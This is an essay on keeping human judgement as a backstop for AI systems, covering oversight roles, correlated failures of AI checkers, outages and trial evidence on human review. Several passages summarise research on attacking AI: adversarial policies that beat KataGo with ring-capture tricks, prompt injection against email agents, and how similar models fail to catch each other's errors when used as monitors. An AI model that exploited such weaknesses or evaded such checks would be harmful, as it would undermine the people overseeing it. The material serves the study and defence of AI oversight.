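# Human judgement as a backstop for AI systems: the argument, its conditions and the design of the role

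## What a human backstop is, and the argument for keeping one

A human backstop is a person or team kept able to detect an AI system's failure, stop the system, or do its task when it fails or is unavailable. Examples include a radiologist who can still read a brain scan unaided when the hospital's software goes wrong, and an air traffic controller who can keep aircraft apart when the computer is down. Many laws, companies and researchers rely on such people. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields increasingly regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

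The argument for this reliance is that machines fail and people can step in, so somebody should keep people around who can. But people can step in only if they have the attention, time, skill and authority to do so, and a hospital can satisfy the wording of a rule even if its staff have none of these. Some of the confusion comes from using the same name for quite different jobs.

### Four jobs beside the same machine

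One example, which Gaube and colleagues also work through, is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The system highlights suspect regions of each scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A patient may die if it misses a bleed, or get unnecessary treatment if it raises a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital's software releases a report only after a radiologist clicks "confirm", and the radiologist, with two hundred reports to get through, clicks out of habit. This radiologist is a routine approver, whose click is required but gives almost no evidence of whether they would have caught a bad report. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same pattern among users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves). People who must approve prompt after prompt develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely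 at what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that an approval step passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

A second radiologist works with the AI on every scan, weighs its markings against the patient's history, and produces better reports than she used to. She is a collaborator, and the hospital can judge her work by ordinary scans. A backstop is needed when the AI fails seriously, which may happen once a year or never. The same person may be good at both roles, but a hospital that has measured only how well she collaborates knows little about how well she would catch a serious failure.

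The clinical protocol names the head of department as the person accountable for missed diagnoses, though he may not have opened a scan in months. Being accountable gives him a reason to care whether the system works, but doesn't by itself enable him to notice when it fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) repeats Ben Green's harsher charge that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk accountability for the damage.

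One person can hold all of these jobs at once, and in a small hospital probably does. Whether she is a backstop depends on what she could do by noon if the AI had started missing bleeds that morning.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement describe where a person stands in a process, but they are loose. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition of "human in the loop" as keeping human input in the decision "at some level", and call it too vague to mean anything in practice. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe human involvement more precisely by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

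In the CT hospital, a human is in the loop if a radiologist must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop if the AI's findings go straight to the emergency team while a radiologist monitors them and can withdraw or correct one. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If the radiologist falls asleep, no findings go out under the first arrangement, and all of them go out under the second, including the mistakes. A detail of the software can determine which role the radiologist has. The radiologist is in the loop if the software sends a finding only after they approve it, and on the loop if it sends the finding after five minutes unless they object.

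"Out of the loop" means that no person can affect the decision in time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives collision detection as an example of a task where this may be the right choice, because people react too slowly. In the hospital, an example might be an overnight triage program that reorders the scan queue with nobody watching. One hospital can easily use all three arrangements for different decisions.

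In Baum and Laux's scheme, a human on the loop can also oversee the system at different times. A radiologist may watch results as they appear, audit them at the end of the week, or set limits beforehand, such as the probability above which the system must raise an alarm. Only a radiologist watching live can protect the patient who is in the scanner now. One who audits weekly is still a backstop, though a slower one, because she can detect a failure and have the system switched off before it affects next week's patients.

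None of these positions guarantees that the person will do the job well. Baum and Laux write that the right place in the chain is typically necessary for effective oversight but never enough, since the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. They also distinguish a person who forms a judgement alongside the machine from one who forms it through the machine, as a surgeon does when viewing a patient's organs through a digital overlay. Even if the surgeon's judgement is excellent, it is a poor check on the overlay.

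Baum and Laux place human oversight, in the sense the law intends, with people on the loop, which is reasonable for a legal category. A backstop, as defined here, can be a person in any position relative to the loop. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's result, and then signs off, is in the loop and well placed to catch an error. A colleague on call to read scans when the server crashes is outside the loop until then.

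In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. As approvals disappear, the remaining person's main job becomes intervening when something goes wrong.

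### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe. They list three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, people identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the human and the AI together outperform either by itself.

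A backstop needs handover and error detection. If the scan reader's server goes down, the failure announces itself, and it is enough that somebody can read scans. But suppose a software update on the scanner makes the AI miss small bleeds while its reports look as tidy as ever. A radiologist with perfect skill and no suspicion will never use the skill. Nor does suspicion help much alone, because a hospital that spots the fault, shuts the system off and has nobody left who can read a head CT has exchanged wrong reports for no reports. (For some systems stopping is safe enough, and the handover shrinks to an off switch. An emergency department is not like that.)

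A human backstop can be useful without synergy on ordinary cases. In an invented example, the AI misses two of every hundred bleeds and a radiologist working alone misses five. For 51 weeks of the year the radiologist makes no difference, and the hospital misses two in a hundred. In the remaining week the faulty update makes the AI miss forty, but the radiologist notices at once, takes over and misses her usual five. With the same number of patients each week, the AI alone would miss 2.7 in a hundred over the year, while the hospital with its backstop misses 2.1. An evaluator who sampled only the ordinary weeks would find no benefit from having her there.

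A backstop does not need to help the human and AI together outperform the better of the two in ordinary cases, which is hard to achieve. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. But a backstop who does too much harm in ordinary cases is worse than none. If the radiologist also replaces correct AI readings with worse ones, and this raises the misses in ordinary weeks from two to three, the hospital averages 3.0 misses a week over the year and would have done better without her.

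### Where the idea comes from

The case for a human reserve predates AI. In 1951, ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised a government board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), lists what people and the machines of the day each did better. Engineers still call this the Fitts list.

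| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
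| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The entry on improvising is the one relevant to a backstop. Fitts and colleagues wrote that human flexibility "provides insurance against complete breakdown in emergencies", and they considered a fully automatic system in which people stay on to take over when equipment fails. They offered modest evidence, mentioning automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down under the load of a disaster, when informed people thought human operators would have got at least some calls through. They also doubted that the arrangement would work, arguing that people are poor monitors and that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. They suggested that, in general, machines should monitor people.

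De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a good approximation but concede that machines had by then overtaken people on some entries. Machine learning, for example, does inductive reasoning, which no machine could do in 1951. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list". These problems weaken the case for a human backstop less than they seem to. The list is a guide for giving each task to whoever does it better, whereas the case for keeping people in reserve can hold even if the machine does nearly everything better, provided that people and the machine don't fail at the same moments.

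That proviso comes from safety engineering. Engineers put several barriers between a hazard and an accident because they expect every barrier to have flaws. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred times, and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in ten thousand times. If they share a power supply or a blind spot, one cause can defeat both (engineers call this a common-cause failure), and the odds of both failing can rise towards one in a hundred. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one such layer within a larger structure of risk management that runs from front-line staff up to regulators and government, and they say it cannot deal with every risk. On this view, a person is attractive as a barrier because they differ from the AI system and may not fail for the same reasons.

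At the Milken Institute's Global Conference in May 2024, Elon Musk said that biological intelligence can serve as a backstop and a buffer when almost all intelligence is digital. According to Axios' *Musk*, a news report on the event, he expects more than 99% of intelligence to be digital and does not know what role people would then have. His remark extends the idea of a backstop from one radiologist working with one machine to all of humanity living alongside digital intelligence, so what is true of the radiologist does not automatically apply.

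### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for keeping a human backstop runs as follows.

1. AI systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Other automatic safeguards may fail along with them.
3. Adding a person lowers the expected harm, after subtracting the harm that the person's own mistakes do.
4. The person can notice the failure, can take over in time, and is free to act.
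5. An organisation can maintain that ability at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, where an AI system's failure would do serious harm, whoever runs the system should keep people able to step in.

The argument needs every premise. If AI systems never failed in unexpected ways, engineers could write a fix for each failure in advance. Without the second premise, the CT hospital could buy another AI reader to check the first, which would cost less than a radiologist and could work at all hours. The third and fourth premises overlap, since a person can't prevent harm from a failure they don't notice, but someone could catch every real failure and still do net damage by interfering when nothing is wrong. A hospital could satisfy the first four premises this year, but the argument could fail there within ten years if its radiologists stop reading scans unaided and nobody pays for the practice they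 need to keep that skill.

The premises can also hold for one task and fail for another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, finishing before anyone could correct it. The fourth premise fails there however well the person is trained, though it may hold in a radiology department. The following sections examine each premise in turn, beginning with how AI systems fail.

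## How AI systems fail, and why a second AI may fail with the first

The first two premises are that AI systems fail in unforeseen ways and that other safeguards may fail with them. Neither is obviously true in late 2026, because AI systems have been improving fast and one company's system can check another's.

### Four kinds of failure

Critics often call AI systems brittle, meaning that their performance falls sharply when conditions differ somewhat from those they handle well. The CT hospital's faulty scanner update could cause errors this way, by making the images slightly grainier than anything in the AI's training data, though the grain wouldn't bother a radiologist.

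Unfamiliar inputs like these arrive by accident, but somebody chooses adversarial inputs to cause errors. A fraudster might alter a scan to hide a bleed. Against an AI agent that reads email, the attack is usually a prompt injection, a sentence planted in a message, which the agent follows as if its own user had written it. High average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker, because somebody who finds the one input in a million that a system gets wrong can keep sending it and cause an error every time.

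A system can also be wrong when nobody is attacking it and the input is ordinary. AI systems have uneven abilities, in a pattern that differs from the human one. The scan reader might find a bleed that most radiologists would miss, then overlook one that a medical student would see, and report both results with the same high confidence. A radiologist who judges the AI as she would judge a colleague will look for its mistakes in the wrong places.

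An AI system can also be unavailable, as when the server goes down. This is the only one of these failures that people are sure to notice, and it is unrelated to brittleness.

### How people beat superhuman Go programs

The best-documented example of a hidden weakness comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid, compete for territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs became far stronger than human players. One of these, the free program KataGo, learned mostly by playing against itself.

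Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human and had already been trained against an opponent playing to beat it. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for how it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's internal values.

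Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They added the rule and trained a new adversary, which induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans. At ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

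The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Anyone relying on that estimate would have had no useful warning.

People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players used the same attack against several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.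 This is good evidence for the first premise, because it shows that a system can be superhuman, popular and open to inspection for years and still have a flaw that nobody has noticed.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program, still using rings.

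Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developer's own method, after another year of training. A retrained ring adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Another adversary won 91% against the same network, at a lower search setting, without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture KataGo needed. The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions a move.

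For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it found a way to win or used up its computing budget, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary, after a longer training run, still won 42% of games against it at the 65,536 setting.

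Tseng and colleagues also considered whether KataGo's type of neural network was to blame. It builds up its picture of the board from small patches, which might make a big ring hard to recognise. They trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. It played at about the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a ring adversary. They now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such a ring.

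This matters for a human backstop because people find the trap easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues report that the variants differ only subtly to a human eye and are about equally easy to defend against. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer argued that there are so many possible ring fights that it hardly matters which variant an adversary settles on. A novice who understands the idea of a ring can handle all of them, whereas KataGo needed fresh training for each new variant and still didn't learn the general idea.

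The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They think that defending a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it safe.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a head start of two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure he could do so consistently. According to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he had said beforehand that winning an even game was "currently impossible". He won the deciding game by patiently taking territory, so the match is little evidence of whether the ring attack works on the 2026 program. Shin needed a head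 start to win, whereas Pelrine, who knew of a weakness in an older KataGo, could give that version nine stones and still beat it. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman.

These results have limited bearing on ordinary use. If thousands of people can play KataGo for years without finding the ring attack by chance, the weakness does almost no harm until someone looks for it. The Go results should worry a bank or an army more than a hospital, unless someone stands to gain from fooling the AI that reads its scans.

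### Does "brittle" still fit?

Researchers have repeatedly published tests that the best language models almost entirely failed, and newer models have then passed them within months. Much of any list of things AI couldn't do in 2024 is now out of date. A human backstop who has learned to watch for last year's mistakes may therefore be looking for the wrong ones.

Resistance to attack has improved too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a training method in which one model learns to write prompt injections while another learns to resist them. Once the defender can withstand one strategy, the attacker moves on to another. Resistance rose fairly steadily on test attacks not used in training, and training against a learning attacker worked better than training against a fixed one.

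That is progress, though Tseng and colleagues' final KataGo could also beat every earlier adversary and then lost to a new one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, explains why this keeps happening. If a defence works by detecting malicious text, an attacker can reword the text until it gets past. The defender can train the detector on the new wording, but the attacker always moves last and can reword it again. The best results in *AutoDojo* came from defences that restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, which work even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack. For example, an agent might be allowed to send money only to an account that its user had named, whatever a message in the inbox says.

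Test scores can also make a system look more dependable than it is. Evaluators often describe an AI agent by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A hospital needs higher reliability than that. Suppose an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time and is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. It would complete tasks of about three and a quarter hours 80% of the time. To get 99% reliability, the hospital would have to keep tasks under nine minutes. Real agents may not follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows how an agent with an impressive headline figure may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

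Scores can also change with the harness, the software around a model that determines its tools, its memory and how long it may work on a problem. In an extreme example from the Go experiments, one adversary beat Tseng and colleagues' final KataGo in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when the same network examined 4,096. A customer who relies on the 4% figure but runs the program at 512 positions to save money will get a much weaker product than they expect.

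So the weak spots in modern systems are getting rarer and harder to find, and a system's average score and stated confidence don't reveal where they are. This is enough to support the first premise. The word "brittle" is misleading if it suggests that any small change will break a modern system.

### Safeguards that fail together

If weak spots are hard to find in advance, the obvious response is to add a second system with different ones. The risk is a common-cause failure, a problem aircraft engineers know well. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety.

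In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately make different mistakes. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. If each program made its own mistakes, that answer would nearly always be right.

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set of tests for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million further cases and compared its answers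 with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst got 99% of cases right. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million cases (a figure calculated from Knight and Leveson's published statistics). They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

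About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is mathematically true but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also suggest that testing may catch mistakes that only one person makes and miss misunderstandings that many people share, in which case careful testing would improve each program but leave the remaining faults more alike.

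Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralise, because the programmers were students, the programs were short, and the result came from a single task. They concluded only that voting among programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli raised a more basic difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently if the software must almost never fail.

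High costs had kept the idea mostly within safety-critical engineering. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started to experiment with the idea again. A hospital could have five models each write a scan reader for less in total than it once paid for one. But this would help only if the models made different mistakes.

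### Language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

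When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, because each question has three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

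Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Good models agree a lot simply because they are good: two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

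A score of zero means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

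Goel and colleagues tested AI checkers by having nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and accuracy alone didn't account for it. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge that shares a mistake with the model it is marking marks the wrong answer as correct.

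They also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% got none. Applying to 20 firms gave those applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

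These numbers may not hold for the AI checkers of late 2026. Both studies used models from before mid-2025, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which differ from reading scans or checking an agent's work. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' favouritism. In *GPT-Red*, attacks that succeeded against one of nine models didn't always succeed against the other eight. A second AI from another company will catch some of the first one's errors, but nobody can assume that the two systems' errors are unrelated, and the evidence suggests that the overlap grows as models get better.

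### The outages of 3 September 2026

Systems can also fail together without making any mistakes in common. On the morning of 3 September 2026, thousands of people couldn't use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok (Miller, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*). According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, the three companies first reported problems between 6.23 and 7.45 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed theirs by about 9.15, and xAI by 10.05.

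Nobody has established a shared cause for the Claude, Grok and ChatGPT outages, although together they look like a textbook common-cause failure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no trouble with their cloud services, nor did the network company Cloudflare report any. SpaceX said that an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected Grok, and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so this may also explain the Claude outage. OpenAI blamed a "routing error" that began at about 7.43. Some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but ITPro reports this only as speculation.

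An analyst gave ITPro the usual advice, that firms should arrange to use several AI providers and have fallback procedures ready. A single firm can protect itself by switching to another provider. But when every firm has the same plan, one provider's outage sends a wave of traffic to the next, which would be a problem for this advice if the domino theory were right.

Outages also seem to be getting more common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports the company Ookla's analysis of data from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption for a service when reports reached more than ten times their usual number. It found six such days among leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. These counts are based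 on complaints and don't show how long any service was down. The rise could partly mean that more people now depend on these services at work and complain when they stop, but that dependence is part of the problem for a firm planning its backstop.

### How much a person can add

A person can be worth having as a checker even if they miss more errors than a machine would. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and a second AI that checks its work misses 10% of errors. If the chance of missing an error doesn't depend on what caused it, 1 error gets through.

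Now suppose that 6 of the first AI's 10 errors come from a cause that the checker shares, such as a gap in the data that both companies trained on. The checker misses all 6 of those and 10% of the other 4, so 6.4 errors get through. A person who misses 30% of errors, three times the checker's 10%, would let only 3 through if the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's weaknesses.

| Who checks the AI's work | Errors left, out of 10 |
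|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| A second AI that misses 10%, independently | 1 |
| A second AI that shares the cause of 60% of the errors | 6.4 |
| A person who misses 30%, independently | 3 |
| The AI with the shared cause, then the person | 1.9 |

In this example, the person is the better choice whenever the two AIs share the cause of more than about 22% of the errors. The example's 60% is invented. The Helm figure, also 60%, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. The calculation leaves out correct answers that the person changes to wrong ones, which could easily outweigh the benefit when the AI makes so few errors.

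A more damaging objection is that the person's independence is only an assumption of the example. In most workplaces, the person checking an AI's answer has already seen it, and people tend to accept the output of automated systems. Suppose that seeing the AI's report leads the radiologist to accept half of its errors without really looking, and that she still misses 30% of the rest. Then 6.5 errors get through, and the hospital would have done slightly better with the flawed AI checker.

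Having her read the scan first would avoid this, but it would take more of her time and still wouldn't guarantee that her errors were independent of the AI's. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers worked separately and made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. People may also pick up a machine's habits by learning from it. After Shin's win over KataGo, a professional commentator credited human progress to ten years of constant training with AI. A radiologist who trained on an AI's markings may have picked up some of its blind spots too. And if a scan is too blurred to show the bleed, neither she nor the AI will find it, whichever reads the scan first.

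## When adding a person lowers the expected harm

The third premise is that adding a person prevents more harm than the person's own mistakes cause. When a radiologist checks an AI's reports, whether this holds depends on her and at least as much on how good the AI already is.

### What one review is worth

Suppose she reviews every report before it goes out. On average, the net benefit of one review is

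p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·W − k

where p is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and L is the loss from each error that gets through. The share of correct reports that she wrongly overrides is f, the loss from each wrong override is W, and the cost of the review is k. So she prevents p·c·L of harm per report and causes (1 − p)·f·W, since only a correct report can suffer a wrong override.

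The table below assumes that the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, that an error and a wrong override each cost $1,000, and that a review costs $2.

| AI's error rate | Correct reports she overrides | Errors corrected per 10,000 reports | Correct reports spoiled per 10,000 | Net benefit per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 100 | 196 | −$11.6 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 100 | 20 | +$6.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 10 | 20 | −$3.0 |

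A radiologist who overrides 2% of an AI's correct reports can do more harm than good. If 2% of the AI's reports are wrong, correct reports outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so her wrong overrides do almost twice as much damage as her corrections prevent. If she overrides only 0.2% of correct reports, her review prevents more harm than it causes.

Then the AI improves, and its error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. The radiologist is as good as before, but she now has a tenth as many errors to correct and slightly more correct reports that she could wrongly change. Reviewing every report now does more harm than good. With these figures, that happens once the AI's error rate drops below about 0.8%.

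The hospital is still much better off with the improved AI. Its expected loss per report, including the cost of the review, falls from about $14 to $5. It would fall to $2 if nobody reviewed the reports.

In practice, c and f may fall as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That would lower c as p falls. A radiologist who comes to trust the AI may also override it less, which lowers f. If she accepts everything the AI produces, both c and f are zero, and the hospital pays $2 a report for a review that changes nothing.

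The formula applies when the reviewer checks every report. Sending her only the doubtful ones would raise the error rate among those she sees and could make her review worthwhile again.

### Average results from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 and published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The analysis compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

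They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, so that a study measuring accuracy could be compared with one measuring essay quality. Across 370 comparisons, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small loss by the usual conventions. The combination did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64.

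The type of task made a statistically significant difference. The combination lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 comparisons. Checking a head CT for a bleed is a choice between options, so the loss of 0.27 is the relevant figure for the radiologist.

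It mattered even more who was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a reviewer becomes worse at choosing when to override an AI as the AI overtakes her.

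The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Vaccaro and colleagues knew from the results whether the person or the AI had done better in each experiment. A hospital has to choose beforehand, and if it wrongly chooses the AI, it may do worse than with the combination.

The average may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI, notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. Newer evidence doesn't suggest that this was because people were getting better at using AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and used almost entirely different studies from their earlier analysis. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

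That second figure comes from the 171 comparisons, out of 1,955, that measured the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They used a model from another family for further checks, but acknowledge that it might make similar mistakes.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 review, raises a more serious objection. It argues that people need opportunities to learn in order to adapt how they work with an AI, and that research should include and test these opportunities. A radiologist who has spent a year learning which scans her hospital's AI gets wrong might have a much better ratio of corrections to wrong overrides than someone who started using it an hour ago. That is plausible, but an experiment would have to last much longer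 than most to show it.

### Recent trials in medicine and forecasting

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and others in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. One group used ordinary reference sources, and the other could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the physicians' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

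In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4, a newer and much stronger model than GPT-4. They gave 101 American physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases with no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. The scoring gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one.

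The physicians wrote better plans in the two groups of cases where they could use AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone on the same cases. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and when they used it at all, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI as they had used it. So the physicians knew things that the AI missed, but on average this didn't make up for the advice they didn't take.

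*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to estimate c and f. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

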